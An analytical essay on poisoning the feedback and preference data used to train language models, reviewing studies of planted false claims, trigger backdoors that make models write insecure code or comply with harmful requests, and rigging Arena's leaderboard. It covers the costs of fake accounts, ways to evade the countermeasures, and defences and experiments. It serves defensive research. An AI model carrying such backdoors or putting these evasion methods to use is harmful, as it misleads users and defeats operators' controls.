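In the summary of the 2026 version, Hilel and colleagues drop the claim about detailed control and write instead that the attack can "inject novel factual claims". This fits the forced-choice results better, because a model can favour a claim without reliably repeating it. They also now describe the coding result more cautiously, as a bias towards insecure practices rather than as exploitable security flaws.

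Other claims became broader. The new summary describes the changes as "system-wide" and says the vulnerability is not specific to one training method, because it also appears under DPO. The DPO effects were small, so they support this second claim only weakly. The summary still describes the result as a lasting change to the model's knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely the invented facts appeared in open-ended answers. The revision narrowed some of the wording, but not the main claim that a single user can change the model for everyone.

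A change can also be "lasting" in two senses. It can outlast the conversation that caused it, as any change to the model's parameters does, or it can survive the next round of training on clean feedback. The experiments show the first but don't establish the second, which an earlier study of code assistants had examined.

### Two earlier attacks

In *FDI* (short for feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied code assistants that learn from users' corrections. An attacker who can edit suggestions writes text that the assistant will train on, and so has more power than one who can only rate them. For ethical reasons, the team worked with Fauxpilot, an open-source code-completion system, rather than attack a commercial product. They added a method for continual training and used public code to simulate five rounds of user feedback.

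The attacks created backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one case, a common comment in a program led the model to suggest an outdated and insecure form of encryption. With only nine poisoned samples among 85,082, the three backdoors worked in 20.5% to 68.6% of attempts. The model had only 350 million parameters, however, and each round made five passes over the data, so it saw every poisoned sample several times.

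When Sun and colleagues poisoned only the first round, at a share of 0.01%, four rounds of clean feedback removed all three backdoors. They conclude that a backdoor cannot persist under continual training unless the attacker keeps injecting samples, but their results at a 1% share contradict this. After four clean rounds, those three backdoors still worked in about 96%, 31% and 92% of attempts. A company therefore can't count on later feedback to remove the backdoors left by a larger attack.

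Three existing detectors did not solve the problem either. When none of the feedback was poisoned, two of them would have discarded 35% and 46% of it. When 1% was poisoned, at most 1.4% of what any detector flagged was poisoned, barely better than choosing at random. Sun and colleagues suggest that companies also consider how trustworthy each account is, though they did not test this.

The same study included an attack that does not change the model's parameters. Some assistants store users' corrections and insert similar ones into later prompts as examples. In a rebuilt version of one such system, 88 of 94 malicious corrections passed the filters, but they produced the attacker's intended result in only 0.6% to 8.8% of later test queries. A company can stop this attack by deleting the stored examples, whereas undoing a change learned in training requires returning to an older model or training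 further.

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to rate anything. The attacker only submits prompts, which the company later uses for reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores the answers instead of a person. These prompts tend to produce toxic answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so training makes such answers more common.

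In these experiments, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training prompts, using a politician's name as the trigger. The toxicity of Llama-2 7B's answers to prompts with that name rose by 26.5% or 226.9%, depending on how the team had produced the poisoned prompts. The larger increase took the average toxicity score from 0.078 to 0.254. The team used ready-made toxicity or sentiment classifiers as reward models, and a company's reward model might not make the same mistakes. But the attack shows that hiding the rating buttons would not be enough if users' prompts still enter training.

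### The replication that would matter most

The next experiment should repeat the attack from *LLM Hypnosis* on a larger model, with a realistic mix of feedback and with defences switched on. The effect of model size is hard to predict. A larger model may have more knowledge that contradicts a false claim, but it may also learn a new claim from fewer examples. The 43% for GPT-5 shows only that a large model can produce the false answer for the attacker to rate.

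The feedback should come from real users and include honest ratings on the attacker's topic. The attackers should use ordinary accounts and submit no more ratings than those accounts plausibly could. If the company normally combines user ratings with annotators' judgements, the experiment should do so too, since those judgements may be what keeps a false claim out of the model.

Four training runs would be enough for the main comparisons, with clean and poisoned feedback each tested with and without the defences. Comparing the two undefended runs would show what the attack achieves, and comparing the two defended runs would show how much of that effect remains. Comparing the two clean runs would show how much useful feedback the defences throw away. The attackers should know the defences and have time to adapt, because a filter that catches only copies of the published prompts would be little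 use.

The main measure should be what the model writes in reply to ordinary questions. A small test can easily miss a rare false claim. If the claim appears in one answer out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. The team should also use dozens of invented facts and repeat the training with different random seeds, since a single fact may be unusually easy or hard to teach. They should then train the poisoned models on another round of clean feedback and ask the same questions again.

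## How much poisoned feedback an attacker needs

When Hilel and colleagues added 100 poisoned records to 10,000 clean ones, their model came to prefer false financial headlines. A large company might train on 10 million records. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records, 100 could still be enough, and one patient user could supply them. If it depends on their share of the data, the attacker would need 1%, or 100,000 records, and probably many fake accounts.

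There is good evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples regardless of the size of the dataset, but it comes from attacks on behaviour that the honest data barely covered. Where honest raters have judged the same behaviour, theory suggests that the attacker needs more poisoned feedback as the amount of honest feedback grows.

### Evidence for a fixed count

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a certain trigger. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as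 much clean text as the smallest.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attack would have required about 5,400 documents.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden any dilution of the attack by the extra clean text. The team therefore also trained the two smaller sizes, 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and double the usual amount of clean text. The attack remained about equally effective.

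In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample had less effect when batches contained many of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. If that also holds for feedback, a daily limit on ratings would slow an attacker down without making each rating less effective.

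The team's last experiments come closest to feedback training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the unrelated clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

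None of these experiments used ratings or preference pairs. The attacker wrote complete documents or answers, which a user with only a rating button can't do. The fine-tuning experiment also included exactly one honest refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, so honest examples on the same topic never outnumbered the poisoned ones. None of the refusals included the trigger, so nothing in the data contradicted the backdoor. An attacker who spreads a false claim about a well-known company may face data that contradicts it.

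### Why unrelated data dilutes so little

Training usually proceeds in small batches, and a single pass uses each record once. Adding a million records about cooking therefore adds more updates without removing those computed from poisoned records. The cooking records weaken the attack only if they also change the parameters behind the attacker's target, which they may do slightly. In the German experiment, the backdoor slowly faded as the model continued training on clean text.

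Honest labels on the attacker's own question have a much stronger effect. Suppose $k$ false labels favour answer B and $h$ honest labels favour answer A, all on the same pair. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will predict that a rater prefers B with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+h}$$

With 100 false labels, this comes to 91% against 10 honest labels, 50% against 100, and 10% against 900. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the dataset. To keep the two answers level, the attacker needs one false label for each honest one.

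Real questions overlap only partly, so an honest rating on a neighbouring question will count for less than a full label. Even so, the calculation suggests that a company needs to know how many honest ratings it has on the topics that someone might want to distort, because it can learn little about its exposure from its total number of ratings.

### Forcing a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a far more ambitious attacker, who wants the trained model's probabilities for all answers to all prompts to lie within a small distance of a chosen target policy. The attacker adds preference pairs to an existing dataset and knows exactly how the training works.

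The proofs for DPO cover log-linear policies. In such a policy, each pair of prompt and answer has a fixed list of numbers, its features $\psi$, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\psi\cdot\theta}$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. A language model is much more complicated because training also changes its internal features, but the simple case allows exact results.

Nika and colleagues proved that, for both RLHF and DPO, the attacker can succeed by adding a number of pairs proportional to the size of the existing dataset. This is an upper bound, so it leaves open whether fewer pairs would be enough. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the dataset's size, which the theorems do not establish.

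The paper's lower bound for DPO shrinks as the dataset grows. It has the form $C - n$, where $n$ is the number of existing pairs and $C$ depends mainly on how far the target lies from the reference model. If $C$ is 1,000, an attacker who starts from an empty dataset needs at least 1,000 pairs. With 400 existing pairs the guaranteed minimum drops to 600, and with 1,000 or more it disappears. The theorem makes no assumptions about the existing pairs, which might already push the model towards the attacker's target. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only for small datasets or distant targets.

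### A minimum number of flipped labels

The theory of label flips gives a better reason to expect that an attacker needs more poisoned feedback as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues analysed DPO for the same log-linear policies, with an attacker who can only reverse existing labels.

Their argument uses the gradient of the loss, the vector of its slopes with respect to each weight. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero. For one preference pair, let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other answer, and let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$ to the gradient. After a flip it contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the difference is

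$$\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The shift does not depend on the weights, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at every point in training. Some training methods that tolerate false labels rely on the same identity. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so $\Delta\psi$ has length at most 2, and one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$.

Now let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target weights. To make training stop there, the flips must cancel $g$ completely. The number of flips $K$ therefore has to satisfy

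$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If $g$ has length 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 40/0.2 = 200 flips. An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of length 4, rather than zero, needs at least 180.

Lowering $\beta$ is normally a weak defence, because it also shrinks $g$. Most of $g$ is normally the sum of the clean pairs' gradients, each of which carries a factor of $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would double the minimum to 400 if $g$ stayed the same, but if $g$ falls to 20, the minimum is still 200. A lower $\beta$ does raise the minimum when a large part of $g$ comes from a separate penalty on moving the weights away from the reference model, since that part has no factor of $\beta$. However, it also weakens the honest labels relative to the penalty.

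### How both results can hold

The DPO loss in this analysis is a sum over all pairs. If the company doubles its dataset with more pairs of the same kind, the clean pairs' part of $g$ at a fixed target roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. For an attacker who wants to dictate the whole policy, the poison share is therefore a more natural measure than the number of poisoned pairs. The same reasoning extends to data injection, which Yang and colleagues do not treat, because a single added pair also contributes a gradient of length at most $2\beta$. An attacker who adds pairs therefore faces at least the same minimum.

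An attacker with a narrow aim wants the honestly trained policy with one change. The gradient is zero at the honest optimum, and moving the weights to make that change alters the gradients only of pairs whose answers differ in the relevant features. The gradients of all other pairs still cancel out, so those pairs add nothing to $g$, however many there are.

Suppose that 1,000 honest pairs are about the attacker's topic and that the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned pairs. Adding ten million pairs about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would leave that minimum at 200. Having ten times as many honest pairs on the attacker's topic would raise it to roughly 2,000, if the penalty term is small. So the model predicts that the attacker needs a constant number of poisoned pairs when only unrelated data grows, as Souly and colleagues found, but a roughly constant share of the feedback on the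 topic when honest feedback on that topic grows.

Label flipping is also limited to feedback that has already been labelled. On an obscure topic that no honest rater has judged, the attacker has to inject data, and attacks on such topics need the least poisoned feedback.

### What a defender can take from the bound

The figure of 200 assumes that every flip has the maximum strength and points in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues also derived a condition that takes the variety of the data into account. If $B$ is the largest shift from any one flip and $\mu$ is the highest cosine similarity between any two shifts, ignoring sign, then $K$ flips cannot succeed when

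$$\lVert g\rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

In the example, $B$ is 0.2. If no two pairs have a similarity above 0.1, the minimum rises from 200 to 628, because flips that point in different directions have a smaller combined effect. But preference datasets often contain near-copies, and two identical pairs give $\mu = 1$, which brings the minimum back to 200. Above the minimum, this argument can't rule out an attack, but it doesn't show that one exists.

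A company could not use these numbers as a guarantee for a language model. The model's features change during training, so the effect of a flip also changes and the limit of $2\beta$ no longer applies. The company would also have to guess the attacker's target before it could calculate $g$. Yang and colleagues tested their theory on at most 401 pairs from a Stanford dataset, with flips chosen in advance so that a successful attack was certain to exist. The general lesson about which honest data forces an attacker to make more flips does carry over.

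### Earlier experiments on preference data

Researchers had been poisoning preference data for several years before these analyses. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr published a backdoor attack, and Wang and colleagues published RankPoison. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues published Best-of-Venom, and Fu and colleagues published PoisonBench, a framework for comparing attacks. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published a further study, and Pathmanathan and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF systems use after training the reward model.

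| Study | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr (2023) | Preference data for a reward model | A trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests |
| RankPoison (2023) | Labels only, with the answers left as they were | Corrupted labels change a model trained with PPO |
| Best-of-Venom (2024) | New preference pairs | Added pairs steer the model towards chosen behaviour |
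| PoisonBench (2024) | Preference data, including data for DPO | Backdoor attacks are feasible in preference learning |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) | Preference data for DPO | DPO is easier to poison than PPO |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | Preference data for a reward model | Poisoned preferences steer the model towards chosen behaviour |

These studies established that the attacks are possible, but they do little to settle whether success depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the dataset. In a dataset of fixed size, the two rise together. Raising the share from 1% to 2% of 10,000 records also raises the number from 100 to 200. Separating them requires changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues note that the earlier work they reviewed on attacks after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's study and PoisonBench, did not do this and often reported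 only shares.

Nika and colleagues concluded from theory that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves away from the reference model, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found in experiments that DPO was easier to poison than PPO. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the theoretical comparison relies on the lower bound that disappears for large datasets. The experiment is the better guide for a company choosing a training method.

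### Poison spread over several training stages

Counting only poisoned ratings can also understate how much poisoned data an attack used if some of it entered earlier in training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on 24,500 example answers, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. They then trained the models on preference pairs, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO. The attacker could poison either stage or both to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with harmful requests.

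Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then brought the trigger's success rate close to zero. A company that tested its model at this point would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

The results for DPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters suggest that something remained:

| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
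|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between two stages, and report that the split works better than using it all on one. But the percentages refer to different datasets: 1% of the preference pairs and 0.5% of the refusals, which is only 22 or 23 examples. If the preference dataset had 40,000 pairs, the attack on DPO alone would use 600 false labels, while the split attack would use 400 and about 22 poisoned examples. The split attack would therefore use fewer poisoned records and be slightly more successful.

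The paper says that each attacker looks negligible alone, but that this is an illusion. That overstates how weak a lone attacker looks under DPO, where one who poisons 2% of the preference pairs succeeds every time. The claim fits RLHF better. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data achieved almost nothing by itself, but it revived the backdoor in the larger models when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals. However, the caption of the chart that shows the reward-model attack failing alone attributes the result to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which the paper says elsewhere resisted the RLHF attack entirely. If the caption is right, the chart is weak evidence about larger models.

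The stages reinforced each other when the attacker used the same trigger in both. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the poison from the later stage dominated if both triggers were present. A round of clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the early backdoor enough that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. Extra clean training can therefore help a company even after its model has been poisoned.

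Ordinary users can't normally write fine-tuning examples, so the combined attack is mainly a risk when vendors supply the data or when a company turns users' conversations into example answers. To judge that risk, a company has to test the finished model and track who supplied data at every stage, because testing each dataset's effect separately would miss it.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how the required poison count changes with both model size and the amount of honest feedback on the same topic. Souly and colleagues varied model size, but not in preference training, and in fine-tuning they increased only the unrelated data. The theory of label flips predicts that honest feedback on the topic affects the required count, but only for log-linear models.

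An experiment could test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings or on their share of the feedback about the attacker's claim. Researchers could fix the unrelated feedback at, say, 100,000 records and include 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 honest ratings about the claim. For each amount, they would increase the number of poisoned ratings until the claim appeared in a set fraction of the model's answers. If success depends on the share, ten times as many honest ratings should require about ten times as many poisoned ones, whereas if only the number matters, the requirement should hardly change. The result may well fall between the two, because honest users will word their questions differently from the attacker and their ratings will cancel only part of the effect.

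The researchers would then repeat the series with models of several sizes trained on identical data. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, but a larger model might also make better use of the honest ratings. Preference training costs far less than training from scratch, so an academic group could afford to run this grid on small models, and companies could extend it to large ones.

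A company could use the result to decide where to spend its effort. If a few hundred honest ratings on a topic substantially increase the amount of poisoned feedback an attacker needs, the company could pay annotators to cover the subjects that attract manipulation, such as medicines, elections and large businesses. If they make little difference, more honest feedback won't protect the model, and the company will have to keep the poisoned ratings out.

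## Controls on accounts, raters and prompts at collection

Before storing a rating, a company can check who is giving it, limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, and decide which conversations may produce feedback. Account checks make poisoning more expensive, though often by only a few dollars. Controls on prompts address the ordinary-user attack more directly, because that attack depends on a prompt worded to make the model give the false answer.

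### The price of an account

Suppose an attacker needs 100 ratings and the company accepts five from each account. The attacker then needs 20 accounts, so the company's security depends on what 20 accounts cost. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, put the cost of such an attack at

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{prep}}$$

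Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the maximum number allowed per account, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The three costs are the price of an account, the cost of each action, and the cost of one-off preparation.

Many online services try to limit fake accounts by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the daily price of this access in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

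| Country of the phone number | Average price | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |

These averages cover many kinds of platform, and an account with a chatbot provider may cost more or less. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the 21% rate, the attacker would need about 95 attempts to get 20 accounts, which would cost $25 at the average US price if the vendor charged for every failure. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

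A company can raise the price somewhat. Much of the difference between the two vendors came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms can now recognise and block. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

A stricter cap on ratings per account adds little to the cost of an attack. Even with one rating per account, the attacker needs only 100 accounts, which cost $26 at the US average. The period of the cap matters more. If a company allows five ratings a day and trains every 90 days, a single account can contribute 450 ratings, which is more than the attacker needs. The cap therefore has to cover all the ratings that go into one training run.

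### What account checks cost honest users

| Control | What it stops | How an attacker gets past it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Repeated anonymous ratings | More accounts | The company can link ratings to a person |
| Phone check | Unlimited free accounts | Bought verifications | Handing over a number; exclusion of people without one |
| Identity document | Most cheap fake accounts | Bought or borrowed verified accounts | Handing over a sensitive document |
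| Payment | Unlimited free accounts | Paying for each account | Exclusion of people who use the free version |
| Rate limit | Many ratings from one account | More accounts | Lost feedback from frequent raters |
| Bot detection | Simple scripts | Rating by hand, or better scripts | Puzzles and tracking of the user's device |

If only subscribers paying $20 a month could give feedback, 20 accounts would cost an attacker $400 a month, far more than the phone checks. A company that already sells subscriptions would need no extra data from those customers, but it would then learn only what paying customers prefer.

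Identity checks can also fail. *SecuritySnack*, a review of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a wholesale site for TikTok accounts with a category advertised as having passed China's real-name registration. Checks that work may still affect honest users. Huang and colleagues warn that users may behave differently once they lose their anonymity. In a chat product, people might stop rating conversations about their health or debts, leaving fewer honest ratings on subjects where false claims do real harm. In *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, experts also accept that stronger checks may add friction for legitimate users, though they were discussing advertising accounts.

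Huang and colleagues suggest basing a rate limit on the distribution of honest users' activity, for example by setting it at the median. Their data from the comparison site Arena contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. A cap of five votes would probably not affect most of these users, but it would affect the most active ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published under the site's previous name, reports a session with 118 votes, all of which counted, whereas a cap of five would have discarded 113 of them.

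Bot detection is useful mainly against attacks that need very many actions. An attacker who needs only 100 ratings can enter them by hand in under two hours, at one a minute, so there is no script to detect.

### Rigged votes on Arena

Arena is the best-studied test of these controls, because researchers can add false votes to its published data without changing the real ranking. Arena doesn't name the models, so anyone who wants to promote one must first recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using training data that cost at most $440 to collect.

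In a simulation, an attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present. Because the site has many models, most conversations don't include the target, so the attacker needs far more conversations than votes.

| Change in the target's rank | Rigged votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
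| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the 3,125 needed to push the third-placed model down. That model had 77,509 honest votes, more than any other in the top five. Low-ranked models usually had fewer votes and were easier to move.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Arena computes all its scores together with the Bradley-Terry model, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. For example, if the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the gap narrows. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places with this method, and by about four when the attacker used only comparisons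 that included the target. The 20,000 figure includes comparisons in which the attacker abstains, so it corresponds to conversations in the table above. The paper's summary reports that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 votes. An attacker with the full voting history gained five places on average, while one who saw only the public scores gained three. Publishing votes lets outsiders check the ranking but also helps attackers rig it.

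Min and colleagues tested three countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a user after 100 identical choices in a row | Removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent | An attacker can vote at random instead |
| Flag users whose votes differ from the usual pattern | Caught random voting and one of the two more efficient strategies | When that attacker cast about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20% and the gain shrank by less than 15% |
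| Discard votes against a strong favourite | Cut the gain from 9 or 10 places at the mildest setting to 6 or 7 at the strictest | Most of the gain remained |

Discarding unlikely votes also distorts the results of honest voting. At the strictest setting, the site ignores a vote for the weaker model whenever the stronger one is expected to win more than 70% of the time. If 75% of honest visitors prefer one model, the filter deletes the other 25% of their votes, making support for that model look unanimous.

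Huang and colleagues also found that attackers could escape the second countermeasure by copying the public ranking in comparisons that didn't matter to them. They proposed publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger alterations worked better but made the published ranking less accurate. They also proposed ignoring repeated prompts, and estimated that the attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 on a new classifier for each new prompt. That estimate now looks too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier still improved the target's rank when they used prompts it had never seen.

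Both teams warned Arena's operator in 2024, and its staff worked with Huang and colleagues on the defences. Arena already had bot protection from Cloudflare, detection of malicious users and rate limits, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA bot test. At that point the operator knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

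Arena's current controls are harder to establish. Its *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like and says that only votes cast before the models' names appear affect the ranking. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention logins, vote limits or bot checks, although Arena may still use them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began correcting for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison in May 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier answers came from the same company's models. Arena could estimate these biases because they appeared across many votes, but an attacker's preference for one model is much harder to separate from an honest preference.

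### Why a ranking is a different target

A company can't use the vote counts from Arena to work out how many ratings would poison its model. On Arena, every vote about a model affects the same score, whatever the conversation was about, so an attacker has to outweigh all the honest votes on that model. In training, a rating's effect depends on the text of the answer, and an attacker can choose a subject that no honest user has rated.

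Manipulating a ranking also takes more effort than poisoning a chat product. Moving a model from second to first took 45,000 simulated conversations, or 750 hours at one a minute. Bot detection and rate limits are well suited to preventing attacks that need this many conversations. A cap of five conversations per account would force the attacker to obtain 9,000 accounts, although these would cost only $2,340 at the average US price. An attacker poisoning a chat product already knows which model is answering and can rate every response, so they can submit 100 ratings in about 100 conversations.

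Someone rigging a ranking can watch the public scores and adjust, while someone poisoning training data may wait months and never learn whether the attack worked. A ranking is also much quicker to repair than a model, because its operator can delete false votes and recalculate the scores in minutes instead of retraining.

Controls on voting also protect training data, because Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

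### Checks on paid raters

A company knows its paid annotators and can decide what they rate, but some of the usual checks catch carelessness better than poisoning. If a company mixes 20 questions with known answers into an annotator's work and requires at least 16 correct, someone who clicks at random between two options has a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. A poisoner who rates everything except the target honestly will usually pass too, unless a test question concerns the target.

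Test questions take up paid time, and they work only when one answer is clearly correct. For differences in tone or style, a test question may just measure whether annotators share the taste of the person who wrote it. Honest annotators often disagree, so a company that dismissed people for unusual answers would lose some honest annotators.

Giving each pair to several raters limits the damage one malicious rater can do. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer answer A and a poisoner always chooses B. If the poisoner is the only rater, B wins every time. If the poisoner is one of three raters and the majority decides, B wins only when at least one of the other two also prefers it, which happens 36% of the time. With three honest raters, B would win 10% of the time. The protection is weaker when honest raters disagree more. If they split 60:40, B wins 64% of the time with one poisoner among the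 three. The company also has to pay for three judgements instead of one.

Random assignment prevents annotators from choosing work on their target. Suppose 1% of a company's annotators are working together to poison 1,000 pairs on one topic. If annotators choose their own tasks, this group might take all 1,000. If the company assigns each pair at random to one annotator, the group will receive about ten. If it assigns each pair to three annotators, the group will hold a majority on an average of 0.3 pairs.

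This calculation assumes that the company has a large pool of raters. Medical questions may need doctors, and if one of five doctors is a poisoner, random assignment gives that person a fifth of the work. Random assignment also fails when a vendor controls the whole pool and returns finished labels.

Paid raters do not necessarily share users' preferences. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated generated text very differently from school teachers. Replacing user feedback with paid ratings would therefore reduce the risk from adversarial users but lose some information about what users prefer.

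### Separating the choice of prompt from the rating

Ordinary users choose their own prompts, so random assignment does not protect their feedback. This choice made the attack by Hillel and colleagues practical. At the 43% rate they measured for GPT-5, an attacker could expect to collect 100 false answers from about 230 prompts. If the model gave the same false answer to a plainly worded question once in 10,000 times, an attacker who could rate only answers to that question would need about a million answers to collect 100 false ones.

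A company could use this difference in the three controls below. They are proposals based on how the attack works, and Hillel and colleagues did not measure their effects.

**Comparisons on prompts the provider chooses.** The provider could occasionally show a user two answers to a question from its own list and ask which is better. InstructGPT's contractors worked roughly this way. Attackers could still vote dishonestly, but they could not choose the topic or make the model produce a false claim.

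The protection would be weaker for behaviour that the model already shows. If the model writes an insecure setting in 5% of ordinary answers to a coding question, an attacker would need about 2,000 answers to find 100 insecure ones to reward. Honest users would also have to read two answers to a question they never asked. They may skip the task or click carelessly, and they can't report whether an answer solved a real problem.

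**Discarding feedback when the user dictated the answer.** A simple rule would ignore a rating whenever the answer repeats a statement from the prompt. A more general rule would compare the answer's probability with and without the user's instructions. If the instructions raise it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the rating is weak evidence of how the model should answer the question without them.

Either rule would also discard honest ratings of translations, summaries and proofreading. It would discard the rating of someone who tells the model it has a fact wrong and then approves the corrected answer, and such corrections may be among the most useful feedback a company receives. Either rule could exempt common tasks, but an attacker could then present the false claim as text to summarise. Attackers could also hint at the claim instead of stating it, although the model would then probably produce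 it less often.

A company could treat a user's rating only as a sign that a topic may need attention. It would reduce the conversation to the basic question, have the model answer again without the user's instructions, and ask other raters to judge the new answer. It would keep the original rating out of the training data. An attacker who praised a false description of an invented animal would at most cause other people to rate the model's usual answer about that animal.

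This takes more control away from the attacker than discarding dictated answers does, but it has more drawbacks. The company has to pay raters or persuade users to do the work. Raters may not know whether a specialised answer is true, and strangers would see a version of a private question. Removing personal details may also remove what made the original answer useful. If the new raters are ordinary users, an attacker may have accounts among them, so the company would still need random assignment and checks on accounts.

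None of the three transfers easily to code editors that learn from accepted suggestions. The developer's project is the prompt, and if the company replaced it with a neutral question, it would lose the context in which the developer accepted the code.

### Measuring the benefit and the lost feedback

Logins and caps change who gives feedback and how people behave, so researchers can't measure their full effect by deleting records from an existing dataset. They could recruit several thousand volunteers to use a chat assistant for their own work over a month. A random half would rate answers anonymously, and the other half would need a verified account to do so. Comparing the groups would show how many people stop giving feedback when an account is required and which subjects they stop rating.

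A separate team, which would know the rules and have a fixed budget for accounts, perhaps $100, would try to plant a set of invented facts and a few insecure coding habits. The researchers would record the attackers' hours and spending, because a control that blocks a script may do little against a patient person.

To test the prompt controls, the researchers could build three training sets from the same conversations. One would contain all the ratings, another would leave out dictated answers, and the third would replace users' ratings with judgements of fresh answers. A fourth set would contain comparisons on prompts the provider chose. The researchers would train a copy of the same starting model on each set, ask each trained model ordinary questions, and count how often the planted claims and coding habits appeared.

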